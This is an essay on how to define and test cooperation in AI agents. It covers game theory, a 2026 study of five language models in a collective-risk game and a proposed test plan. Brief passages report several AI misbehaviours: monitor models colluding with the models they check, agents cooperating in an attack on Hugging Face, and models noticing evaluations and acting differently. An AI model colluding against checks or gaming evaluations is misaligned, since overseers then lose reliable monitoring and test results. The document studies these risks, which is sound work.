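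In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish players can sustain cooperation by playing grim if another round is likely enough. If both instead have w = 0.4, each values mutual cooperation at 4.2 and defecting against a cooperator at 5, so each is still tempted to defect. But if A starts defecting for good, B values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1.4, so B would rather be exploited than punish A as grim requires. If A foresees this, it can defect from the start and get 5 a round while B gets nothing, whereas two selfish players cooperating under grim would get 3 each.

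An earlier section showed that when players care about others, cooperation with a grim partner can be sustained with a lower chance of another round. That calculation took the partner's policy as given, but here the partner must also be willing to follow it. For weights between 1/4 and 2/3, the partner isn't willing to punish defection. Below 1/4, players are still willing to punish, and above 2/3, they don't want to defect against a cooperator. So making two selfish players slightly or strongly altruistic does no harm in this game, but making them moderately altruistic can.

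Even moderate altruists have another threat. After A defects, B could defect in every later round while A cooperates as a penance. With w = 0.4, both would be willing to do this, and the threat would deter A whenever the chance of another round is at least 27%. However, both players have to expect this punishment, so they again need a convention.

An altruist's exploitability can also do harm before anyone exploits it. Bernheim and Stark argue that an altruist may take undesirable actions to discourage another person's later behaviour, leaving everybody worse off. For example, parents who know they could never refuse to pay a grown child's debts might tie up their savings in something nobody in the family particularly wants.

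### Different standards of fairness

Players who want to be fair to each other may disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| Joint choice | Payoffs | Total | Lowest payoff | Product |
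|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow the same coin toss | 3, 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A player who wants the highest total payoff chooses Bach, and one who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible chooses Stravinsky. Both standards are impartial, but if each player sticks to its own, both get 0 in every round. In a symmetric game, such as the doorway game, a coin flip that both players can see would solve the problem, because it is acceptable under every impartial standard. In this game, the coin flip is best only if outcomes are judged by the product of the payoffs.

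Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play one another. In two social dilemmas with a single obvious form of cooperation, the agents usually cooperated with unfamiliar partners. In two games with several reasonable agreements, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same standard and much worse with partners trained on a different one. A pair could get the top score by doing as well as possible under any of the standards used in that game, so these results weren't an artefact of scoring everyone by one side's standard.

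One game used a grid with two kinds of coins. Collecting one kind together gave the highest total payoff but favoured one player, so a standard that took inequality into account let the other player sometimes take a coin alone. Agents that maximised the total payoff treated some of these moves as defection and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When such an agent detects that its partner is following a different acceptable standard, it picks again at random from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards in the set. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. However, a partner that accepts only one standard can exploit an agent that accepts both, because the flexible agent always ends up following the partner's standard. The method also assumes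 that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which makes it much easier to distinguish a different idea of fairness from selfishness.

In these experiments, the agents failed because of their policies as well as their objectives. An agent that wanted the highest total and knew its partner would always choose Stravinsky should choose Stravinsky too, since a total of 4 is better than nothing.

### Where kindness helps

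The Stag Hunt is a more favourable case for kinder objectives. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt and also for both to forage, but both players prefer the first. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked which of these equilibria learning agents reach.

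Suppose hunting together pays 2 each, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 3/4. For a player that values its partner's payoff as much as its own (w = 1), the threshold is 3/8, because it also wants to avoid leaving its partner to hunt alone. If players start with random beliefs and update them as they play, a lower threshold makes them more likely to end up hunting together.

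Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this range of favourable starting points grows as either player becomes more prosocial. If even one player is prosocial enough, learning leads to joint hunting from any uncertain starting belief. With the payoffs above, that guarantee requires a player who cares only about its partner. But in simulations of the two-player game, one agent that cared equally about both players helped almost as much as two such agents. A selfish designer might therefore benefit from building a prosocial agent, provided the agent's partner can learn.

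The theorem covers two players who learn from each other's choices in a game where they rank the equilibria in the same order. It concerns which equilibrium the players are likely to reach, whereas the price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium is. The theorem doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner may learn to exploit a prosocial agent.

The benefit also varied in larger games with five agents. Making one agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that the whole group would hunt when the other four interacted only with that agent, but it had little effect when all five interacted with one another.

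Prosocial agents did worst in the weak-link game, where five players choose how much effort to put into a project whose success depends on whoever works least. Players still coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium when all five were prosocial and the reward for success was high. If everyone is making the same low effort, a player who works harder alone lowers their own payoff and helps nobody, so an altruist has no more reason to do it than a selfish player.

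## Five language models in a collective-risk game

In some group projects, success depends on the group's total effort rather than the smallest individual effort. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game of this kind in 2008 to study how groups deal with the threat of climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. Players don't get their contributions back. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a single random draw decides whether they all lose what they have left, which happens with probability p. The fair share, an equal split of the target, is 20 units per player, or 2 a round.

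In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play this collective-risk game. They chose models that a company might use to run many agents at once: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Because they varied the risk, the partners and the prompt, we can apply all three definitions of cooperation to the same agents.

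### When contributing is good for the group

The players start with 240 units between them. Let X be the final size of the pool. If the pool reaches the target, the players keep 240 − X, which is largest when X is exactly 120 and leaves them 120. If the pool misses the target, they keep (1 − p)(240 − X) on average, which is largest when nobody contributes. Hitting the target exactly is therefore better when

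120 > 240(1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

Each player keeps 20 units if the group hits the target exactly. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 4 units at a risk level of p = 0.9 and 36 at p = 0.1. Huynh and colleagues used eleven risk levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the best possible result across them averages 25.5 units per player.

This affects which action we should call cooperative. If contributing counts as cooperating, the game can be a social dilemma only when p is above 1/2. Below that, everyone in the group is best off if nobody contributes.

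When the risk is high, contributing is also weak evidence of concern for others. If the other five players contribute their fair shares, a selfish player can keep 20 for certain by doing the same, or 40(1 − p) on average by contributing nothing, so contributing is better for it when p is above 1/2. If nobody else contributes, a selfish player should keep its money, because it can't reach 120 alone. The game at high risk is therefore closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

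### Groups of identical models

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games, ten in each condition. In 550 of them, six copies of one model played each other at the eleven risk levels. In the standard prompt, the researchers called the pool a "climate account", wrote that the group "must" reach the target, and mentioned twice that this meant 2 units per player per round. They did not tell the model what to aim for. The table gives average contributions per player and the units each player kept, averaged over the draw.

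| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Contribution at higher risks | Games reaching target | Units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 to 21.6 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7 to 20.1 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0 to 18.9 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6 to 39.9 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 below p = 1/2, 20 above | | 25.5 |

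Four of the models barely changed their contributions across the positive risk levels. People in the 2008 experiment did respond to the risk. Half of the groups succeeded when it was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

The next table shows how each model scores under all three definitions. The outcome measure is the welfare index at p = 0.9, scaled so that a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if it hits the target exactly. The policy measure is how often a model contributed nothing in round ten when the pool stood at 108, which meant the group needed 2 units from every player. It covers all games with the standard prompt. The objective measure is whether any welfare weight fits the model's contributions in self-play.

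| Model | Outcome: welfare index | Policy: skipped a needed last payment | Objective: weight that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9 | 9% | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.0 | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.7 | 2% | Open |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.1 | 93% | None |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.1 | 0% | None |

Grok contributed the most and its groups always reached the target of 120, so a tester counting contributions or successes would rank it at or near the top. But its groups reached the target in about the seventh round, and each player then put in another 13 units on average, which helped nobody. Grok's policy is cooperative in the sense that it almost never falls behind its share, but at p = 0.9 the outcome was worse than universal defection. Its players kept 1.8 units each, less than the 4 they could have expected if no one had contributed.

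Qwen's groups did about as badly for a different reason. Its players contributed 2 units in nearly every round until the last, when 95% of them contributed nothing. If every player had repeated its move from round nine, all 110 groups would have reached the target.

A selfish player should defect in a known last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but usually not in this game. Suppose the pool stands at 108, the other five players are about to contribute 2 each, and a player has 22 units left. Contributing 2 reaches the target and leaves the player with 20 for certain, while skipping leaves it with 22(1 − p) on average, so it does better by contributing whenever p is above 1/11. Huynh and colleagues also placed Qwen with five scripted partners who contributed 2 in every round, at risks from 10% to 90%. Qwen skipped the last contribution in 47 of 50 games, and the group missed the target by 2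 units each time. At p = 0.9 this left Qwen with 2.2 units on average instead of 20. Qwen skipped just as often when the others' contributions were enough without it, so the skip seems to be triggered by the round number rather than by a calculation of advantage.

GPT-5.6 Luna rarely skipped a contribution that the group needed, but it skipped 53% of the time when the other five could reach the target by contributing 2 each. Skipping saves a single player 2 units if the others contribute, but when six copies play together, too many may skip at once. Luna's groups reached the target in 92% of the games in which they were exactly on pace before the last round, but in only 27% of those in which they were ahead.

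Gemini did best at high risk, where its groups split the target almost perfectly evenly. They did the same at p = 0.1, where they kept 45% less than they could have. If a cooperative outcome is one with the largest possible total, Gemini's outcomes are cooperative (to within a few units) when p is at least 1/2 and uncooperative when p is lower, although its policy hardly changes.

### Contributions that help nobody

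Suppose an agent gives each of the other five players the same welfare weight, w, and expects each of them to contribute 20. If it also contributes 20, it keeps 20 and the others keep 100 between them. If it contributes nothing, it has 40 and they still have 100, but everyone loses everything with probability p. Contributing is at least as good when

20 + 100w ≥ (1 − p)(40 + 100w), which means w ≥ (1 − 2p)/(5p).

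At p = 0.3, an agent should contribute its fair share if w is at least 0.27. At p = 0.1, w would have to be at least 1.6, which means valuing others' payoffs well above its own. At p = 0, no value of w is large enough, because missing the target does no harm, so contributing lowers the agent's own payoff and leaves everyone else's unchanged. This holds whatever the agent believes about its partners and however much it dislikes risk.

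All 240 players controlled by Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok in the zero-risk games contributed. Concern for others can't explain this. Their contributions at zero risk also make their contributions at other risk levels poor evidence of concern, just as giving to computers does in public goods experiments with people. From the games at p = 0.3 alone, we might have concluded that Gemini's welfare weight was at least 0.27.

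A similar test is possible once the outcome is settled, when further contributions can't change whether the group reaches the target. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five partners who never contributed, or with five who always contributed 4. With partners who never contribute, the target usually becomes unreachable after round six. With partners who always contribute 4, the pool reaches 120 by the end of round six even if the model contributes nothing. The table gives the model's average contributions before and after the outcome was settled.

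| Model | Before, partners contribute 0 | Before, partners contribute 4 | After, partners contribute 0 | After, partners contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Early contributions could be a reasonable way to find out how the partners behave, but later ones are wasted whatever the partners do. Qwen and Grok kept contributing anyway. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the waste. It was possible to work out the total, since Claude, Gemini and Luna almost always stopped in time.

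Claude and Gemini therefore contributed when reaching the target was pointless, but stopped once the group was certain to reach it or no longer could. They may have treated reaching 120 as the task, whether or not anyone's payoff depended on it, which would explain both results. A utility function made up only of payoffs can't represent that objective.

### How close the models came to the best response

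Two more kinds of scripted partner brought the total to 1,000 games. One always contributed 2, and the other copied the group's average, which in practice was also 2 every round. Huynh and colleagues found the most profitable response to each kind by checking all 59,049 sequences of moves the model could make. The models earned the highest possible payoff in only 186 games. In all of these, the best response was to contribute the fair share, and the model did so. Every model contributed something in every game it played.

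The figure of 186 measures how well the models served their own average payoff, not how cooperative they were. The distinction hardly matters in the 500 games with partners who always contributed 0 or 4, because contributing couldn't help anyone. It does matter with fair-share partners. At p = 0.3, the benchmark counts a contribution of 20 as a mistake, but an agent with w = 0.5 would deliberately contribute 20 if it knew it had such partners.

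The models did respond to their partners. When partners gave a fixed amount, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For an agent that always chose the best response, risk and that interaction would have explained half of the variation.

### Stating a selfish goal

The standard prompt stated no goal, so Huynh and colleagues tested whether its wording had implied one. A neutral version removed the words "climate" and "disaster" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target. Another version kept the neutral wording and added the statement that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

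| Model | Neutral, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, the neutral wording made little difference, but the selfish goal almost eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions. These two models could evidently identify contributing as pointless when the prompt made their own cash the objective. We can't conclude that selfishness itself made the difference, because a prompt to maximise the group's payoff might also have stopped these wasted contributions, and Huynh and colleagues did not test one.

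Even with the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini contributed their fair share at p = 0.1, where contributing nothing earns more on average. Strong risk aversion could explain this, because a player who contributes nothing, expecting the group to miss the target, has a 10% chance of ending with nothing. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for someone who cares only about average payoffs. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player with a coefficient of at least 0.85 prefers a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. A player with a coefficient of 1 or more prefers the certain 20 at any positive risk. Risk aversion could also explain why Luna, with the standard prompt, contributed nothing at zero risk and a fair share at every other level. It can't explain why the other four models contributed at zero risk.

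In separate questions that did not affect the game, the researchers asked which plan gave the higher average payoff: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude was always right, Gemini was right 99% of the time and Luna 84%. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions did not. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing paid more, yet it contributed 18 units. These mismatches don't prove a mistake, because a risk-averse player could answer correctly and still prefer to contribute. The question would have been more informative at zero risk, but the researchers asked it only at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

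### What happens to the partners

In another 1,500 games, two different models played together. The table shows how the sixth player's identity affected the average number of units each of the other five kept at p = 0.9.

| Sixth player | Five Gemini players kept | Five Qwen players kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.0 | 4.0 |
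| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.2 | 13.5 |

If we measure a model's value to a group by comparing the group's results with and without it, Grok adds almost nothing for Gemini players, who reach the target anyway. It adds more than 11 units each for five Qwen players, because its extra contributions usually make up for the ones they skip. Grok itself kept only 8.8 units in those games, and the same habit of contributing extra leaves a group of six Groks badly off.

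Gemini's exact split is efficient but leaves no margin for a shortfall. Across all three risk levels in this part of the study, groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Claude's groups, which tended to contribute slightly more than necessary, reached it in all 30 games with a Qwen player.

Whoever contributes less in a group always earns more on average than the others in it, unless missing the target makes losing everything certain. In a simulated population of six agents that copied higher earners, Qwen therefore became the most common model at all three risk levels. At p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, groups in that population reached the target less often than if models had been picked at random. With 30 agents meeting in random groups, Gemini became the most common model instead at p = 0.5 and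 p = 0.9. Copying higher earners can thus favour either of these very different policies, depending on the size of the population.

### Limits and other evidence

Some of these labels depend heavily on the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues deleted the two hints about an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 to 35 units and its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it. The Qwen agents also kept only half as much, because they now contributed more than the target required. One rewording of the full prompt lowered Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6, close to the fair share. A tester who had started with either of these prompts would have labelled the model differently. Claude's, Gemini's and Luna's averages were much more stable, at least until the prompt stated a goal.

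The study covers one game, in English, with one fairly small or non-reasoning model from each of five developers. The researchers tried only one wording of the selfish goal, and only in self-play. The paper is from October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a test of stronger models in the same game yet.

Results from other games don't suggest a simple trend. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 cooperated 95.4% of the time in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas Tewolde and colleagues saw defection in one-shot games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games. A stronger model might therefore waste less in the collective-risk game but also contribute less when the group needs it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models in simulated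 races to develop AI and found that a model could recall the rules correctly but still calculate expected payoffs poorly.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes the reverse of the zero-risk test, a setting in which agents lose almost nothing by helping others and are explicitly instructed to help. Across eight models, capability did not predict cooperation. An agent that understands both settings and gives even a little weight to others' welfare should help in this one and contribute nothing in the zero-risk test, where contributing helps nobody.

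## Choosing a definition and designing the test

### Matching the definition to the purpose

The right definition depends on the decision that the test will inform. Suppose a company already knows its suppliers' policies and plans to use an agent to deal with them. The company needs to know the agent's policy, because the agent's response to each supplier's moves determines what will happen. Knowing the agent's motives adds little while the game stays the same. A welfare weight estimated from allocation choices could mislead the company, since the models that Abels and colleagues tested weighted both players equally in allocation tests but almost ignored the partner in games. An average outcome score could also mislead it, because a policy such as tit for tat scores low when paired with always defect, even though it would cooperate with a supplier that cooperates.

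An agent trained to have a cooperative profile could still be selfish if the training matches were long enough for cooperation to benefit it. It might also learn to recognise the usual test partners and treat everyone else worse, and then the outcomes would be poor as well.

Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new game requires an estimate of its objective. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, give the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. If it cooperates out of concern for the group, it should continue when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, but if it cooperates because copies share its goals, it should stop. The agent's cooperation rate in the old game doesn't show which objective it has. Cooperation rates also predict little about bargaining. In Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality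 but diverge on cooperation*, models that cooperated often in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when dividing a sum.

Play in other games is probably the best evidence of an agent's objective. Abels and colleagues found that models of behaviour fitted in one social dilemma kept some predictive value in the others, while models fitted to allocation tests did not predict play consistently. An agent trained on allocation tests could also learn to be generous when a prompt asks it to allocate something and stay selfish everywhere else.

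Choosing a training target is harder, because training can raise the score at the expense of whatever the score leaves out. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor warns that building a measure into the training signal would make it much less useful as a measure. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes an outcome-based target, which is to minimise the partner's regret. This regret is the payoff the partner would get in whichever efficient equilibrium is worst for the partner, minus the payoff the partner actually gets.

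In the doorway game, where the player who goes first gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2, that starting payoff is 2. If the agent takes turns with its partner, the partner averages 2.5 and has a regret of −0.5 a round. If the agent always yields, the partner gets 3 and has a regret of −1. Training on this score would therefore favour always yielding over taking turns, and an agent can always yield without caring about its partner. A requirement on the policy, tested with many kinds of partner, seems a safer target, as long as the developer keeps the tests of objective and outcome out of training.

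The outcome matters most when comparing whole systems of agents. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The team's policies and objectives might have looked cooperative, since agents that aim to help each other can still fail to coordinate.

A group can also get a high outcome score by harming people whose payoffs the tester left out. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) point out in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that some safety arrangements rely on one model to check another and fail if the two collude. An index based only on the two models' payoffs would count their collusion as successful cooperation.

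Assigning responsibility requires evidence of how much an agent contributed to a result and why. Comparing the result with what would have happened with a substitute in the agent's place shows how much it contributed, and evidence about its objective helps explain why. Cassel and colleagues discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, some of them sacrificing their own task scores to help others. They may have helped because they cared about one another or because they regarded the whole group as themselves, and a policy score can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only whether they helped.

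Credit for outcomes is a poor training target too. Training on the Shapley value, with "always defect" as the reference policy, would encourage an agent to let defectors exploit it.

### Whether one definition is basic

We wouldn't need to choose among the three definitions if they described the same thing, and Taylor's account of goals suggests how one might show that they do. On this account, a system has a goal if it chooses actions that it believes will make some consequence more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. An objective is then a pattern of choice, and we don't need to look for a motive behind it.

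Let Π(g, h) denote what an agent does after history h in game g. Holding the game fixed and varying the history gives the agent's policy. Varying the game shows what its choices tend to bring about, which is its objective. Adding a partner and playing the game gives an outcome. The three definitions would then differ only in whether they range over histories, games or partners. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.1 defects in the standard matrix, but it would help in games where helping lowers its own payoff by less than a tenth of what the partner gains, and this would reveal its objective.

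Taylor's account is hard to test because it refers to beliefs. Suppose two agents press a button that harms their partner, one knowing this and the other thinking it helps. They make the same choice with opposite goals. We could try to infer their beliefs from their choices in further games, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because even a complete record of choices fits many combinations of goal and error.

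A language model's choices may also follow no stable pattern. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) described each of seven economic decisions in many ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a model of behaviour to the choices made under some descriptions and used it to predict choices under another. It often predicted worse than a model fitted directly to choices under the new description. Predictions transferred better for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for the other language models tested, most of which were small or are now old.

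Abels and colleagues found something similar when they told newer models to care only about the environment. The estimated weight on the environment, which should have been 1, averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. A defender of the reduction can answer that such an agent has no stable objective, only a policy for each game. That answer is consistent, but it means the objective-based definition can't be applied to some of the agents people most want to test.

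Someone might instead identify the objective with whatever inside the agent causes the pattern. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It found a direction in a model's internal activity that affected giving in the dictator game, then tested the effect of shifting the activity along that direction in other games. In a trust game, the shift raised the average investment from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, and a shift the opposite way lowered it to 2.8%. The same intervention hardly changed answers to three reasoning questions that didn't involve other people. This suggests that choices in different games have a common cause, although a direction that can be used to change choices may not be what normally produces them.

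The reduction is weakest for outcomes, because they also depend on the agent's partners, which even a complete description of Π doesn't specify. The reduction is still useful for showing that the three definitions draw on overlapping evidence. But a tester has only a sample of Π, and learns little about other games or partners by sampling many histories in one game with one partner.

### Cooperation and exploitable altruism

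The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because few people would deploy an agent that others can exploit. A precise definition could require the agent to sustain cooperation with partners that cooperate, and to keep its total loss to a partner that always defects, compared with mutual defection, below a fixed limit however long the match lasts. Tit for tat meets both conditions, since it loses 1 point to such a partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Always cooperate and Forgiver fail the second condition because they keep losing points, 1 per round for always cooperate and an average of half a point per round for Forgiver.

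*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperativeness as a tendency to prefer joint outcomes, and measures it separately from altruism and competitiveness. An agent can be both cooperative and competitive, as members of a sports team often are. The scale runs from −3 to +3, and on some questions the less cooperative option is scored as correct, so an agent can lose marks for accommodating others too much.

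The questions need more checking. A language model wrote them, each with an intended range on the scale. A second model, which did not see the intended ranges, recovered the exact range for only 30.5% of the questions across all 28 traits in the battery. For 83.2% of the questions, both ends of its range were within one level of the intended ones.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's reason for requiring that cooperative agents not be exploitable is practical. It explains why exploitable agents are a poor choice among strangers, but not why they shouldn't count as cooperative. If two agents work for the same owner, it can be sensible for one to give up points whenever the other gains more. The foundation's *Research Grants 2025* states that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, and the requirement makes sense in those cases. For general use,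 it seems better to report exploitability alongside the cooperation scores than to make it part of the definition.

### Measuring properties in place of play

Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that more experiments with classic games will tell us how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She proposes studying the separate properties that make cooperation succeed or fail, measuring how each one affects the results of interactions and how strongly a given agent has it. Her list has 27 properties, including altruism, spite, the ability to predict other agents, keeping commitments at a cost, and exploitability.

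Her first objection to classic games is that their simplicity makes it hard to generalise from them. In more complex games, it is harder to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also probably in models' training data, and their behaviour can change when the same game is framed differently. Many models are poor at pursuing goals, so their cooperation may not reflect any strategic intention. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave differently from usual.

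Dong and colleagues' results support her concern about framing. Weak strategic skill is now a less general problem, since the 25 models in Affonso's study performed similarly in coordination games and came close to theoretical benchmarks in several competitive games. But some models in Huynh and colleagues' study kept paying into a pool after this had become pointless, so a tester still has to check competence in each game.

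Perrault and Wilder searched three models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed they were being tested. The models were choosing how to share tasks and credits with another model in a simulated economy. GLM 5.3 mentioned a test or simulation in 19% of responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never. Even when the prompt told the models that they were in an evaluation, GLM mentioned it only 46% of the time, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

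Tests of separate properties face some of the same problems. A question about altruism also has a particular wording, and a model may recognise it as a test. Tilli answers that researchers can measure one property with many different tasks, at least some of which would be harder to recognise as tests.

She has doubts about the proposal. If researchers overlook an important property or define it badly, their earlier results may become useless. An agent may also show a property in one group but not in another. She would therefore still use simulated games as a check, with researchers predicting how a group will fare from its agents' properties and then letting the group play.

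Her objections apply most strongly to treating a cooperation rate in a familiar game as a measure of cooperativeness. They apply less strongly to most of the plan below, which uses simple games to isolate one property at a time.

### A test plan

The plan is for a language model, X, that might replace an earlier version of itself. The plan uses the standard matrix and ten-round matches.

| Step | What happens | Amount |
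|---|---|---|
| Comprehension checks | X answers ten questions about the rules in each of four wordings | 40 questions |
| Allocation choices | X chooses at six prices of giving, in four wordings and two option orders | 48 choices |
| Test partners | X plays five scripts, 20 matches each, without knowing the length | 100 matches |
| Last-round and zero-benefit conditions | X plays tit for tat, knowing its rule and the length | 40 matches |
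| Cross-play | X plays four other agents and its own copy, 20 matches each, and the earlier version plays the same four agents | 180 matches |
| Welfare scoring | The tester scores the cross-play matches | No new matches |

The total is 320 matches. Before starting, the tester should run a few scripted players with known scores through the software. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that one benchmark had recorded default values as choices when it couldn't read a model's answer, and had used the wrong equilibrium as its standard. Models that reason at length before answering are especially likely to produce unreadable answers, because they may run out of space before giving a move. The tester should keep every raw reply and treat unreadable ones as missing.

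The comprehension questions cover the payoffs, which action earns more against a known move, and whether the partner can respond after the last round. As in the study by Huynh and colleagues, X answers them in separate conversations so the questions don't affect its play. If all 40 answers are right, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 0.91. If X makes many mistakes, its later choices are poor evidence of an objective, and the tester should explain the game better before going on.

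**Allocation choices.** In each choice, X can give up 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.5 points so that the other player gains one. An agent with welfare weight w does so whenever the amount it gives up is below w. Varying the wording and the order of the options gives eight choices for each amount, which is enough to notice if X merely prefers the first option.

X plays against five scripted partners. One always cooperates and another always defects. A third defects only in round three, and a fourth only in rounds three and four. The fifth starts by cooperating, then defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates after any other result. If X starts by cooperating, four of the five will exploit it at some point, so X is exploited in 80 matches. Its move right after the first exploitation in each match gives 80 roughly independent observations. If X retaliates every time, the lower bound on its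 retaliation rate is 0.95. The tester should divide the matches equally among four wordings, then check whether a profile based on three of them predicts X's play in the fourth.

**Last-round and zero-benefit conditions.** A language model reads the history of a match from its prompt, so the tester can save the first nine rounds and present the tenth in four versions. In the basic version, the tester tells X that this is the last round and that nobody else will see its move. In the second, the tester will discard the partner's points for the round, so cooperating helps nobody. In the third, X is told that its next partners will see its move, and in the fourth, that the match will continue.

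If X cooperated in round nine, tit for tat will cooperate in round ten. An agent that cares only about the payoffs should therefore cooperate in the basic version only if w is at least 2/3, and should never cooperate when the tester discards the partner's points.

The version with an audience is adapted from Perrault and Wilder. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more to other models when it learned that future partners would see its choices, which suggests an interest in its reputation, while the amount Claude Fable 5.1 gave hardly changed. Perrault and Wilder also compared descriptions that should make no difference to a self-interested agent. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for a model described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described in the same words as a "fork". They interpret this as a sign that its concern for another model depends on how close that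 model is to it. It could also be an ordinary framing effect like the ones Dong and colleagues found, so this plan doesn't rely on such comparisons.

**Cross-play.** In half the matches of each pairing, the software reverses each move with 5% probability, or about one move per match. This shows whether the agents recover from mistakes. For comparison, the earlier version of X plays the same four agents under the same conditions.

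**Welfare scoring.** The tester calculates the welfare index twice, once from the total payoff and once from the lower payoff, and each time subtracts the earlier version's score from X's. Rounds within a match depend on one another, so the match should be the unit of analysis. Huynh and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole games. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.3 between matches, 20 matches give a margin of about ±0.13 and 80 matches about ±0.07.

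### Reporting the result

The figures in this report are invented. K, L, M and N stand for four other language models, which a real report would identify by name and version.

| Score | Result | 95% interval | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** matches in which X was not the first to defect | 98 of 100 | 0.93 to 0.99 | Five scripts |
| **Policy:** cooperated straight after its first exploitation | 8 of 80 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Four scripts that defect |
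| **Policy:** points lost per match compared with mutual defection | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.0 | Always defect |
| **Objective:** welfare weight from allocations | Between 0.75 and 1 | See below | Unnamed recipient |
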